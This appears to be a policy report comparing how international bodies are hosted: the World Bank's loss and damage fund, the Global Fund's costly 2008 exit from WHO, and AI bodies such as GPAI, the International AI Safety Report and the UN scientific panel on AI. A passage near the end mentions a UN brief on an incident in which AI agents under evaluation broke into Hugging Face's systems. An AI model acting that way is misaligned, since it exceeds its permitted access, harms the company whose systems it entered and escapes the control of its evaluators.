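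The World Bank's *Agreement on the Hosting Arrangements for the Secretariat of the Fund*, signed in October 2024, gives the fund's board more power over its executive director than governments have over the IPCC's Secretary. The board appraises the director, and a Bank vice-president comments on administrative matters before entering the board's appraisal in the Bank's records. The board can start dismissal proceedings for poor performance, and the Bank can start them if the director breaks the Bank's staff rules.

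Staff loyalty is a more awkward issue. The Bank's founding articles require its staff to owe their duty "entirely to the World Bank", whereas the FSB's articles require its Secretary General to owe duty entirely to the FSB. The Bank's hosting agreement with the fund gets round the Bank's rule by treating staff as fulfilling their duty to the Bank when they work for the fund. This is sensible as long as the two organisations want the same thing. When they do not, staff can ask the Bank's own ethics unit for advice on conflicting loyalties. If a dispute with the Bank department that hosts the secretariat prevents the secretariat from doing its work, the executive director can take the matter to the board's co-chairs. Under the agreement, the two organisations "may" develop joint guidance on conflicts of interest, but they do not have to.

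Such conflicts are likely because the Bank has several roles. It hosts the secretariat, looks after the fund's money as trustee and may also apply to run projects that the fund pays for. Secretariat staff, who are Bank employees, check proposals before the board decides on them, and they could favour the Bank's proposals without being told to. Once the fund has made enough grants, the board can test for this by checking whether the Bank's proposals move faster or succeed more often than those of other applicants.

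The agreement also gives the Bank a limited veto. The Bank need not carry out a board decision that would change the scope or manner of the secretariat's activities unless the board has consulted it and obtained its consent. Any contractor would want some protection against new duties, but "manner" is broad enough that a host could probably use it to obstruct the board.

The secretariat leads the fund's communications but has to coordinate its plans with the Bank's external relations department. The Bank is not allowed to make the fund pause its fundraising, which is a useful safeguard when both organisations approach the same governments.

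Governments have also made it easier to leave. The FSB's agreement with the BIS renews automatically unless someone objects, whereas the World Bank's role as host of the loss and damage fund ends on 31 December 2028 unless both sides agree to extend it. That year's climate conference will decide whether to make the arrangement permanent or turn the fund into an independent institution, according to Climate Funds Update's *Fund for responding to Loss and Damage*. Either side can give notice earlier, but the hosting then continues until after the second annual climate conference following the notice, for at most 24 months. The fund would therefore have considerably more time to find a new host than WHO's partnerships, which have six months.

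Governments had leverage over the Bank because they had an alternative. If the Bank had not accepted the conditions within six months, the board would have started looking for a country to host the fund. The Bank accepted in June 2024, just before the deadline. A hosted body has much less leverage if it asks for safeguards after its staff have moved in.

The promised benefits of hosting by the Bank have been slower to appear. The independent secretariat took over only in late 2025, about two years after the Dubai decision. Until then the board relied on an interim secretariat with staff from two UN organisations and another climate fund. The Bank's name has not brought in large sums either. Governments pledged about 661 million dollars in Dubai but only about 144 million more in the next two years. Cuts in development aid probably explain some of the drop, and a standalone fund might have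 raised even less.

### Protection from governments

A different concern is that international officials leave governments with too little control. In *Organizational Progeny* (2014), the political scientist Tana Johnson argues that officials in existing organisations often help to design new ones and tend to shield them from interference by states. In her account, they value their own independence and want similar freedom for the new bodies. If this is right, a host's staff could protect a new body from a powerful member that wanted to suppress an unwelcome finding.

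Johnson compared a sample of intergovernmental organisations by who had designed them, and found that governments had weaker means of control over those that international officials had helped to design.

The pattern may have another cause. Governments may ask officials for more help with technical organisations and also give those organisations more freedom, whoever designed them. A comparison would have to separate the effect of the officials from the effect of the task, which is difficult because governments decide when to ask for help.

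Formal protection can also matter less than money and participation. The IPCC's hosts helped create it, but they could not stop the United States from deciding to leave or other governments from blocking its budget. The hosts' earlier Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases was much more independent of governments but had far less influence.

Protection from states is also different from independence. The Global Fund's board, which included governments, did not fully control the fund's staff because they were employed by WHO. This fits Johnson's argument that international officials can weaken states' control, but it was also the dual governance problem that the board wanted to escape. For the loss and damage fund, governments wrote the conditions themselves and used them to protect the new body from its host.

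## Leaving the host: the Global Fund's separation from the World Health Organization

The Global Fund's board asked for a study of alternatives to WHO as host in September 2005, and the Fund became independent on 1 January 2009. The board spent more than two of those years deciding whether and when to separate, which left about thirteen months for most of the practical work.

### A slow decision and a tight deadline

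The Fund never meant to stay with WHO permanently, but the two organisations reviewed their agreement every year and kept extending it. In November 2004, the executive director's performance objectives included a plan, due within a year, "for transition to a fully independent entity". The Fund signed its headquarters agreement with Switzerland the following month. This removed one obstacle to leaving, because foreign staff living in Switzerland would stay exempt from Swiss tax after WHO stopped employing them.

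The board was less committed than that objective suggests. According to the Global Fund's *Transition from WHO* (2005), the finance committee had to ask the board what it intended, and the board responded by asking for more analysis of the options and their costs. On 3 November 2006 the board chose independence over closer integration with the UN, but only in principle. The Global Fund's *Transitions Option Project* shows that the board postponed its final decision until April 2007, when it expected a detailed plan.

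The plan was not ready by April, mainly because nobody had solved the problems of pensions and travel. The board let the work continue and did not set an end date until 13 November 2007. Under the Global Fund's *Transition from Administrative Services Arrangement* (2007), the agreement with WHO would end no later than 31 December 2008.

The staff's elected council had already complained that the board's timetables were too short and that work on the exit proceeded in "fits and starts". It also thought the Fund should settle its long-term size and role before designing its own administration. This objection was fair, because the Fund had to design a payroll and a pension scheme for an organisation that might soon almost double in size. About 250 people worked for the Fund in early 2007, but the Global Fund's *Budget 2008* (2007), approved on the same day as the deadline, provided for 451 posts.

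### What the Fund had to replace

The 33 services that WHO supplied ranged from building security to payroll. Some were easy to buy elsewhere. For example, a broker found that the Fund could match WHO's health and accident insurance at no extra cost, including cover for staff who already had HIV or other illnesses. The finance committee's paper of April 2007 gives the following estimates for the main items.

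| Item | Replacement | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| UN pension scheme | Separate membership of the UN scheme, or a new scheme | Up to $10 million once, then $0.2 million a year |
| UN travel document and security | National passports, visas and a private security firm | $0.4 million a year |
| Health and accident insurance | Commercial policy | No extra cost |
| Tax treatment of Swiss and American staff | Payments to cover their tax | $0.2 million a year |
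| Tax treatment of staff living in France | Reimbursement for about three years | $0.9 million a year, plus up to $0.5 million for moves to Switzerland |
| Computer systems | The Fund's own integrated system | $2.5 million once, then $1.2 million a year |
| Administrative work | Seven new posts | $1.1 million a year |
| Specialist advice | Consultants | $0.4 million a year |

Pensions were the most expensive problem. Under the UN scheme, people who leave with less than five years of contributions get back what they paid in but lose their employer's share. About 90% of the Fund's staff had not reached five years. By the end of 2007 the scheme would hold about $20.2 million in contributions for them, two thirds of it from the employer. The Fund stood to lose up to $10 million of this and would then have to pay it again into a new scheme.

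The finance committee wanted the Fund to join the UN pension scheme as a member in its own right. But the scheme admits only international organisations, and early discussions suggested that a Swiss foundation like the Fund might not qualify. Being a foundation had let the Fund start without a treaty, but it now made leaving the WHO harder. The board declined to endorse the committee's preference and told the secretariat to pursue "the most beneficial arrangement", according to the Global Fund's *Transition from the Administrative Service Agreement with the World Health Organization* (2007). That November the board asked for a new cash balance scheme, in which each employee has an account that grows with contributions and interest.

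Management argued that such accounts suited an organisation that might not be permanent, since staff could take their money with them when they left. The staff council replied that without the UN scheme's guaranteed benefits, the Fund would struggle to keep its promise that nobody would be worse off. Both points are reasonable, as the new scheme was better for staff who planned to stay three years and probably worse for those who wanted a UN career.

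Doing without the UN travel document was cheaper, but the document was harder to replace. In 2006 the Fund bought nearly 2,000 air tickets, and 50 people used about 40% of them. Half of these people came from developing countries, and some had passports that made visas hard to get. The International Federation of the Red Cross managed without the UN document, but it relied on local offices to arrange visas and security, and the Fund had no country offices. The finance committee's paper warned that the Fund might have to reassign some of its country managers because of their nationality.

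A security firm could provide briefings and evacuation, but each country had to grant immunity from arrest itself. Aidspan's *Main Decisions Made at Board Meeting* reports that in November 2014, almost six years after the Fund left the WHO, the board was still worried about the risk to the Fund's staff and money. Progress had been limited, and the board asked for an annual list of countries that had failed to grant the usual protections.

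### The audit of 2008

The Fund's inspector general reviewed preparations for the exit while they could still be changed. His team worked from 16 June to 30 August 2008 and made two seven-day visits to Geneva. They reviewed documents and interviewed 26 people, including consultants, the leaders of the finance committee and a WHO official. They then compared the preparations with seven principles that the board had approved in 2006, including that the exit should cause minimum disruption and should not leave staff materially worse off.

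The inspector general could not examine the cost or quality of the new services, because most of them did not exist yet. He rated the following five risks as high:

- Staff might react badly to new terms of employment that the Fund had not finished writing, and plans to help them through the change were behind all the other preparations.
- The new pension fund might not be ready, because the finance committee still had to settle its main features.
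- Delays in signing contracts could hold up other work, since the new purchasing rules were on hold.
- The Fund had not assigned anyone to clean the data for its new computer system or to test it.
- The managers in charge of the exit had no overall schedule showing which late decisions would delay everything else.

The body of the audit lists the plans to help staff through the change as a sixth high risk, while the summary combines them with the terms of employment.

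The inspector general concluded that this was "a very high risk project" and that its controls were inadequate. He defined a task as high risk if it was urgent, other tasks depended on it and nobody had prepared a proper contingency plan, regardless of how much damage a failure would do. The rating therefore reflects poor planning more than a likelihood of collapse.

Management agreed that the project was risky but called some of the conclusions subjective. It pointed out that the second visit took place in August, when several important people were on leave and others were dealing with WHO's new computer system. Management had a point about timing, since the situation was changing every week. But it also declined to fill in the usual table showing who would act on each recommendation and by when, even though the audit had found that the project lacked such a list of names and dates. The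 inspector general noted the refusal "with concern".

The staff council described management more favourably than it had the year before, and said that cooperation had been very good. Its main remaining complaint was that staff would get only two months to consider their new terms, when they had asked for three to six.

The Fund left on the planned date, partly by putting off improvements until 2009. It planned only a basic computer system for the first day of independence and left many detailed staff rules until later. Its on-time departure does not show that the inspector general was wrong, both because the Fund postponed this work and because he was trying to prevent a failure.

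### WHO's new system and its withdrawn offer

Two decisions by WHO made the exit harder. WHO had planned to move the Fund onto its new computer system in January 2008, which would have left almost a year before the separation, but the move did not happen until the end of June. The Fund's specialists then had to make WHO's system work, keep the older systems running and prepare the Fund's own system in the same six months.

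Systems of this kind normally take one to three years to develop. The Fund had less than six months, and no time to run the old and new systems side by side. If its payroll was not ready, it planned to pay people fixed amounts based on their earlier salaries and correct any errors later. The inspector general suspected that the Fund had got poor value for money by choosing its software in a hurry. The Fund's main consultant, ATOS Origin, thought that moving the data a second time would at least be easier because WHO and the Fund had both chosen Oracle software.

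WHO also offered to help with payroll after the Fund's secretariat asked the finance committee, in March 2008, to consider postponing the exit. The Fund would employ its own staff from January 2009, but WHO would keep paying them, on WHO's pay scale, for up to nine months. The committee therefore recommended keeping the deadline. The Global Fund's *Transition from Administrative Services* (2008) records that the board accepted the offer "with gratitude" on 29 April and asked for a legal agreement. Aidspan (2008) reported that the board knew it could not put all the new arrangements in place by the end of the year.

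In May WHO said the plan was not technically feasible. The Fund lost nine months it had been counting on, but kept the deadline that the offer had justified. It decided to write its own pay scale by January instead of copying WHO's complicated payroll for a few months. The inspector general thought a detailed timeline and risk analysis would have been particularly useful then, since the board could have used them to reconsider the deadline.

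WHO was struggling with the new system itself and had moved much of its administration to an offshore service centre at the same time. There is no sign that it withdrew the offer in order to punish the Fund for leaving. But a host can disrupt an exit unintentionally, as WHO did by offering the payroll service before checking that it could provide it. The board had also relied on the offer before anyone signed a contract.

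The pension fund was late for other reasons. The finance committee was supposed to approve it by March 2008, but the Global Fund had to renew the committee's authority to do so in April. The agreement with the UN scheme on transferring contributions, planned for July, was also delayed.

### What the exit cost

In November 2007 the board approved up to $18.4 million for the exit. This was about seven times WHO's 2008 service charge of $2.6 million, or about a tenth of the Fund's operating budget for that year. According to the inspector general, $12 million was to preserve the value of staff pensions, and $6.4 million was for software licences, systems, policies and procedures. In April the estimate for one-time costs had been only about $13 million, even on the worst assumptions about pensions and staff moving house.

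The running costs are harder to establish because the audit's figures contradict each other. It puts the total at about $4.9 million a year and the incremental costs, meaning the extra cost of leaving, at $5.1 million, but the extra cost cannot be larger than the total. Switched labels cannot explain the error, because WHO's charge, which is the difference between the two figures, would then have been only $200,000.

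The April 2007 paper suggests that the audit's total of $4.9 million is more plausible than an extra cost of $5.1 million. The paper gives a total of $3.5 million a year and subtracts WHO's 2007 charge of $1.9 million, which leaves an extra cost of $1.6 million. Reimbursing the tax of staff who lived in France would temporarily raise the total to $4.4 million, which is close to the audit's total, especially since the Fund was growing. An extra cost of $5.1 million would have meant a total of about $7.7 million, more than twice the April figure.

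The total of $4.9 million is therefore probably right, but this is an inference, because the board's decision of November 2007 gives only the maximum for the one-time costs. The decision and the April paper both include seven new posts, whereas the audit mentions five, so the audit's summary of the costs may contain more than one mistake.

The table compares each possible total with what WHO charged in 2008 and with the roughly $5 million WHO had warned it might charge.

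| Yearly cost outside WHO | Compared with WHO's $2.6 million charge | Compared with a $5 million charge |
|---|---|---|
| $3.5 million (April 2007) | $0.9 million more | $1.5 million less |
| $4.4 million (April 2007, with tax for staff in France) | $1.8 million more | $0.6 million less |
| $4.9 million (the audit's total) | $2.3 million more | $0.1 million less |
| $7.7 million (the audit's extra cost plus WHO's charge) | $5.1 million more | $2.7 million more |

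### Savings or control

The exit made little sense as a way to save money. In the best case, with WHO charging $5 million a year and the Fund managing on $3.5 million, the Fund would have needed about twelve years to recover the $18.4 million. If the Fund's yearly costs had been $4.9 million, it would have needed more than 180 years. Leaving out the pension money, which mostly went to protect staff, shortens the best case to about four years. But the board had no good reason to expect the best case, because its estimates had been rising.

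The board also had the higher cost estimate when it confirmed the exit in November 2007, which suggests that saving money was not its main aim.

The evidence that the Fund left to gain control is much stronger. The April 2007 paper says that the board chose independence after discussing the Fund's difficulties with dual governance and which arrangement best supported its mission. On the day it accepted WHO's payroll offer in April 2008, the board also stressed the importance of "full Board ownership" of staff policy, according to the Global Fund. When the Global Fund announced its independence that December, it spoke of flexibility, its own organisational culture and more efficient ways of working, but did not claim that leaving would reduce its costs.

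Some staff doubted that dual governance was a real problem. Their council asked the finance committee for specific examples of how it had harmed the Fund's performance, and one manager wrote that it posed "no practical obstacle". Another employee thought this was true for most people, but not for those in finance, administration and human resources, who had to follow two sets of rules. The staff had their own reasons to stay with WHO, but they were right that the Fund had raised about $10 billion and built up a large grant programme while it employed them.

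They also warned of drawbacks that would not appear in a budget. Some thought that governments in recipient countries listened to the Fund because they believed it was a UN body. One country manager expected UN agencies to start charging for technical help they had felt obliged to provide for free. Others feared that donor governments would find it harder to justify large payments to a private foundation.

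By 2007, however, WHO's warnings about charges and exceptions meant that the Fund would have to pay more for less freedom if it stayed. On the most plausible figures, independence cost about $2.3 million a year more than WHO's 2008 charge. That difference was a little over 1% of the Fund's operating budget. Independence would take up a much larger share of a small body's budget, because even a body with only thirty employees needs a payroll system and a pension scheme.

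### Other bodies that left, and some that stayed

In the April 2007 paper, the Norwegian government says that Gavi had also outgrown its host. Gavi, an alliance that pays for vaccines in poorer countries, had its secretariat inside UNICEF, the UN's agency for children. Norway proposed a "business park" where several such organisations could share services and keep their UN privileges. Switzerland suggested a similar cluster outside the UN system. Both ideas were too undeveloped for the Fund to rely on.

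Gavi left UNICEF at the start of 2009, at the same time as the Fund left WHO. The Fund had been a Swiss foundation since 2002, but Gavi was an alliance that worked through UNICEF, with a separate American charity managing money for it. So Gavi also had to bring the alliance and the charity together under one board, in a Swiss foundation, while taking over its own administration. Switzerland granted it the status of an international institution later that year.

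The World Trade Organization had made a similar break with the UN's employment system before either of them. The Fund consulted it and used its experience to estimate how much pension money the UN scheme might keep. The trade organisation had also put its professional and support staff on a single salary structure, which the Fund wanted to do too.

Governments planned a much earlier exit for the Green Climate Fund, which pays for climate projects in developing countries. At the Durban climate conference in December 2011, they gave it an interim secretariat in the Bonn offices of the UN climate convention's secretariat. They decided that this arrangement should end by the climate conference of late 2013. The fund opened its own headquarters in South Korea in December 2013, within weeks of that deadline.

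This exit was easier mainly because the Green Climate Fund had little to move. It did not approve its first projects until 2015, so a late payment or a computer fault could not have interrupted any grants. Its interim staff had not built up years of pension rights either. But a short hosting period also has a drawback, since the fund had to recruit permanent staff and settle in a new country before it could do much of the work it was created to do.

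Staying with a host can also be sensible. The FSB has let its agreement with the BIS renew, and it would lose nearly all its funding if it left, whereas the Global Fund was already covering its own costs when it left the WHO.

### Terms that make leaving cheaper

A hosting agreement should allow enough notice to complete the slowest task in separating. According to the finance committee's paper, a new pension scheme normally takes a year to set up, and a large computer system can take longer. WHO's usual six months would be too short for either, and the loss and damage fund's maximum of 24 months is more realistic. A fixed end date, like the Green Climate Fund's, makes governments plan for separation early, but it can also force a body to leave before it is ready. Combining the date with a right to extend is safer.

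An agreement can also oblige the host to keep running payroll for a set period after the exit, at an agreed price. If WHO had owed the Fund nine months of payroll from the beginning, it would have had a reason to choose a new system that could handle this, though the clause could not have guaranteed that it did. The same clause could stop the host from moving the hosted body onto new software in the year before it leaves, or at least make the host pay for the extra work.

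Portable pensions would probably have saved the Fund the most money, because pensions accounted for about two thirds of the $18.4 million. In 2002 the Fund and WHO could have asked the UN scheme to release the employer's contributions for anyone who had to leave the scheme because of a separation. Or the Fund could have paid into individual accounts from the start. That would have made the Fund less attractive to people from UN agencies, who made up about 42% of its staff in early 2007 and could keep their existing pensions when they joined. A transfer agreement would have avoided this, but it would have needed the UN scheme's consent.

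The agreement should also say what happens to the staff. In August 2008 the Fund let its employees choose between moving to an equivalent post at the Fund, negotiating their departure, or having WHO treat their posts as abolished under WHO's rules. The inspector general saw a small chance that some would collect WHO's compensation for a lost job and still work for the Fund, at considerable cost to the Fund. An agreement could prevent this by stating that anyone who accepts an equivalent post is not entitled to compensation.

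The Global Fund's separation was simpler because it already had its own legal personality. It could sign a headquarters agreement four years before it left, whereas Gavi had to reorganise itself legally during its exit. But personality under Swiss law left doubts about membership of the UN pension scheme and did not protect staff outside Switzerland. A body that expects to send people to difficult places should start asking governments for immunities while its host's protection still covers its staff.

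Access to data costs less to arrange. The Fund's finance team was among the best prepared for the exit, partly because it already downloaded WHO's records into its own accounting software and could have used that software if the new system had failed. The people estimating pension costs lacked information from the UN scheme. A host could regularly give a hosted body a copy of its staff, pay and pension records in a format that other software can read. This would cost most hosts little, but it would cost more for a host that was replacing its computer system.

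## AI bodies that already work through borrowed staff

The Global Fund stopped being a hosted body when it left WHO. The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), in which governments and outside experts worked together on AI policy, stopped being one when its host absorbed it in 2024. Other AI bodies still depend on borrowed staff, including a scientific report whose secretariat sits inside one government's institute and a UN panel that draws its staff from seven parts of the UN system.

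### The Global Partnership on AI

GPAI began in 2018 as a French and Canadian proposal for an international panel on AI, modelled on the IPCC. Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024) reports that every G7 government except the United States supported it. The United States joined in 2020, partly to influence the design and partly to build a coalition that would isolate China. The Trump administration wanted no association with the climate panel, so the founders changed the name. The administration also supported the OECD as host, to keep the new body close to the OECD's work on AI.

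The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) started in 2020 with 15 members, about two years after it was proposed. The delay came largely because governments disagreed about what they were creating, so a host could have done little to shorten it.

The OECD provided only the secretariat for GPAI. France and Canada had wanted an independent institution under their own leadership, and they accepted the OECD mainly for legal and administrative convenience. They gave the substantive work to two expert centres, in Montreal and Paris, which oversaw the working groups and brought the experts together. Other member governments felt that the two founders were in control, and even the OECD had no clear way to contribute to the work. France and Canada had a great deal of influence over GPAI and the OECD had very little, although critics of hosting usually worry that the host has too much.

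The two centres also made it harder to raise money. Governments can pay the OECD fairly easily, but they find it nearly impossible to fund a centre that belongs to another government. To attract members, the founders had let them expect that contributions would be minimal, voluntary or in kind. The budget was therefore uncertain, and staff left often. Brookings estimates that a new international body needs at least five to seven million dollars a year, guaranteed for five years. That is well under half the annual cost of the FSB's secretariat.

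The experts and the governments also disagreed about GPAI's purpose. Many experts thought they had joined to recommend policies. The United States and some large European countries insisted that governments would make policy elsewhere, and that GPAI should supply practical tools for carrying it out. The experts grew frustrated and produced little that governments could use, so GPAI got less attention. Meanwhile the OECD, which hosted GPAI, had its own expert group that produced a definition of AI, a scheme for classifying AI systems and a project to track AI incidents. This gave experts who wanted results good reason to work with the OECD instead.

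In July 2024 the OECD's Secretary-General announced that GPAI would merge with the OECD's AI work. The combined body kept GPAI's name and had 44 member countries, six of them outside the OECD. GPAI's experts were to join the OECD's network of experts, and the budget would come from members' regular dues and voluntary contributions for particular projects.

The merger can be read as a failure of the hosted model. GPAI lasted four years as a separate body before its host, which worked on the same subject with steadier funding, took it over. A host that does the same job better can absorb a hosted body without interfering in its decisions.

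Brookings presents the merger as a sensible consolidation. GPAI had grown from 15 members to 29, including Argentina, Brazil and Senegal, and the OECD could offer them a dependable budget and a direct route into its policy recommendations. Brookings made this forecast only two months after the announcement, so it is not evidence that the merger worked.

The evidence from before the merger fits the second view better. GPAI's trouble with money and control came mostly from the centres outside the OECD, and its confused purpose came from the governments that founded it. Hosting contributed to these problems in one way, because nobody had settled which work belonged to the OECD and which to GPAI. The merger also disadvantaged the six countries outside the OECD, which had joined a separate partnership and now belong to a body inside an organisation they have not joined.

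### The International AI Safety Report

At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, 30 countries agreed to support a shared scientific report on the risks and capabilities of the most advanced AI systems. Britain, the host, commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead the report and placed the secretariat in its own AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI).

An interim version appeared in May 2024, six months after the summit, and the first full report in January 2025, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024). The full report was only slightly late, as it was planned for the last quarter of 2024. A second full report followed in February 2026, with shorter updates in between.

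The IPCC finished its first assessment 21 months after its first session, but it had a larger task and more governments to satisfy. Britain already had a ministry that could employ people, so it could begin without negotiating a budget, a hosting agreement or a voting rule with anyone.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists nine secretariat staff at AISI and others at Mila, a Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. So the Chair has help from people who do not work for the British government. The arrangement is otherwise close to a programme, because the report has no governing board or legal personality.

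Its independence depends mainly on the Chair. *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the UK government's principles and procedures for the first report, gives the Chair the final decision on that report's scope, writers and wording. An advisory panel of government nominees comments on drafts but cannot block them. Members who still disagree with a near-final draft can ask for their views to appear in a footnote or an appendix. The report also makes no policy recommendations, which gives governments less reason to argue over it. A later update, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it.

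These rules protect the text better than the process of writing it. The secretariat advises the Chair on whom to recruit as writers, collates the advisory panel's comments and coordinates the edits that follow. It also advises on making the report suitable for policymakers. Someone condensing comments from 30 countries can easily make one objection look more important than another without meaning to favour the host. Publishing the comments and the replies would let outsiders check for this.

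Britain also has advantages that the rules don't limit. It chose the Chair and kept the copyright of the first report. The advisory panel consists of nominees from the countries invited to Bletchley, along with the EU, the OECD and the UN, so Britain largely decided which governments got a seat when it chose whom to invite. AISI also tests AI models and publishes research, so the report's writers may have to assess work by the secretariat's colleagues. None of this shows that Britain has changed a finding, but a government that distrusted Britain would have grounds to ask whether it had.

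In January 2025 the UK government promised to provide the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report until participating countries agreed on a suitable long-term international home. More than a year later, the secretariat was still at AISI, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, published by the report's Office of the Chair.

Moving the report would be much simpler than the Global Fund's exit from WHO, because the report pays no grants. But the British staff work for AISI and would probably stay there. A new host would get a Chair, a network of writers and a tested method, but would have to find most of the secretariat itself. The report is also exposed to changes in British policy, because Britain's promise is open-ended and the 2024 principles set no notice period.

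### The UN's scientific panel

Governments committed to a UN scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, but took another eleven months to settle the details. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution adopted without a vote on 26 August, created both bodies "within the United Nations" and limited them to non-military uses of AI.

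Under the resolution, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. Members must disclose conflicts of interest. Each year the panel produces a summary report that informs policy without prescribing it, and it can publish shorter thematic briefs when it sees a need.

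The UN held an open call for members from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and received more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The Secretary-General then recommended a list of 40, which the General Assembly approved on 12 February 2026. At their first meeting on 3 March, the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs.

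The panel's preliminary report came out on 1 July, four months later. By then the members had held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. Choosing the members had taken longer than writing the report. The report came 21 months after the Global Digital Compact, roughly as long as the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank took to get from its founding memorandum to its first loans. A host with offices in place could do little to shorten the time governments spent negotiating the resolution.

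Bengio leads both this UN panel and the International AI Safety Report, which makes the two easier to compare. Britain appointed him directly and had an interim report within six months. The UN needed five and a half months after the resolution just to appoint its members, mostly because it sought legitimacy by accepting applicants from any country and choosing experts from all its regions.

### Who works for the panel

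In the resolution, governments asked the Secretary-General to support the panel "within existing resources and mandates", using staff from across the UN system. The panel's preliminary report (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) lists the secretariat's 21 members.

| UN body | Staff | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies | 9 | Coordination, fundraising, logistics and communications |
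| UN University | 3 | Editing and drafting |
| UNESCO | 3 | Rapporteurs |
| ITU | 2 | Rapporteurs |
| UN human rights office | 2 | Rapporteurs |
| UN Industrial Development Organization | 1 | Rapporteur |
| Department of Peace Operations | 1 | Rapporteur |

The digital office coordinates the secretariat and supplies its largest group of staff, although Oweke, the former negotiator, says governments had been unwilling to give it the job. In his article for the Council on Foreign Relations, he attributes their caution to the way UN bodies compete for mandates and a shrinking pool of donations, with some lobbying governments or interpreting the rules to suit themselves. Spreading the work over several agencies makes it harder for one to dominate, but could also bring their rivalry into the secretariat.

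The three drafters answer to the panel for the content and language of what they write, and to UN University for administration. This unusual arrangement is a clear answer to the problem of dual governance, and it applies to the staff with the most direct influence on the text. However, the report's explanation covers only the drafters. The nine rapporteurs come from bodies that mostly have their own interests in AI policy, and the panel could usefully explain whom they answer to.

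According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the secretariat does not direct the panel's scientific work, and the panel's findings need no UN review or approval. Governments do not approve the text line by line, unlike with the IPCC's summaries. The panel could therefore publish within months, but governments will find it easier to disown a report they never approved.

The founding resolution did not set rules of procedure. Oweke points out that the panel's members had to write their own, although most were unfamiliar with the UN and the panel met mainly online. He adds that four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. In February, Britain asked the members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish the result.

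Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel has not yet shown that it is independent. The panel's report gives a broad consensus without explaining where members disagreed or how they ranked topics. It names four donors, the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and a private foundation, the Omidyar Network Fund, but does not give the amounts, any conditions or the split between money and in-kind help. Tucker and colleagues also object to the secretariat sitting in the UN's digital office, which has its own policy mandate. They propose pooled funding and a firewall between the secretariat and the scientific work.

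The critics say this is not evidence of capture. One of them, Dignum, served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so the criticism does not come from opponents of the idea. Their strongest point is about money. The secretariat acknowledges that the panel could not have done its work without these donors, so the UN's existing resources were evidently not enough. Publishing the amounts would take little work, and the resolution already includes a request that voluntary contributions be made public.

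The panel has also responded quickly to events. On 21 September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI announced its first thematic brief in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The brief examined an incident from that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The panel released it before editing was complete, in time for world leaders' annual meeting in New York. Another brief, on helping countries build their own AI capacity, was available by 20 November, according to UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. The panel's next annual report is due in May 2027.

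The panel could not easily leave the UN, because the UN gave it its mandate, appointed its members and provides its staff. At a review in 2027, the General Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel's terms of reference, although the current members' terms run until February 2029.

### The Global Dialogue and the two largest AI powers

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting for governments, companies, researchers and civil society. It borrows staff from the Secretary-General's office, the digital office, ITU and UNESCO. Its first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, alongside a large AI conference that ITU already ran. The United Nations consulted for six months beforehand and received more than 1,500 written submissions (United Nations, 2026).

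The resolution provides for a summary of the session by its two co-chairs, who in 2026 came from El Salvador and Estonia. The session was never meant to produce binding rules. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed reactions from a private discussion held two weeks later. Some participants saw the first real chance for poorer countries to shape global AI governance, while others found the Geneva talks abstract. Participants also noticed that the panel has a three-year remit, whereas the Dialogue currently has a mandate for only one more session. The panel could therefore still be writing reports for the Dialogue after the Dialogue has ended.

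The United States let the founding resolution pass without a vote in 2025. Six months later it insisted on a recorded vote on the panel's members and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because of the panel's Russian member. The American representative called the panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence", AP (2026) reported. She refused to "cede authority over AI" to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and said the selection was not transparent. Two Americans nevertheless sit on the panel, and a White House adviser spoke at the Dialogue in July, though the United States took part only at working level.

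Part of this objection would apply to any body open to every government, whether or not it borrowed its staff. But the United States also told the UN to concentrate on its "core missions" of peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. So choosing the UN as host lost the panel some goodwill in the country with most of the world's AI computing power, though it also helped to win over the 117 countries that voted in favour.

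China was one of them, and two Chinese experts are members. Its representative urged the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". The November brief took up that subject, but this is weak evidence of Chinese influence, because governments as a group had ranked capacity-building first in the consultations before the Dialogue. Most other participants put safety first.

China has meanwhile pursued a standalone alternative, the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues describe pointed out that no Western country and few African ones had signed up, and said the organisation was more about optics than clear commitments. China can take part in a hosted panel as one participant among many while also leading a new organisation of its own.

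### The AI summits

The Bletchley meeting began a series of international AI summits, which later moved to Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The series has no permanent office. Each host country supplies a temporary secretariat from its own officials and largely sets the agenda. Britain's meeting was called the AI Safety Summit, and France's the AI Action Summit.

This is a quick way to start, because the host only needs to organise one meeting. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a policy memo from early 2025, credits the series with the Bletchley Declaration, a set of safety commitments by AI companies and the International AI Safety Report. It attributes these to the summits' unusual format, regular schedule and ability to get concrete commitments from governments and companies. But it describes the series as an "improvised sequence" that needed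 a more formal structure.

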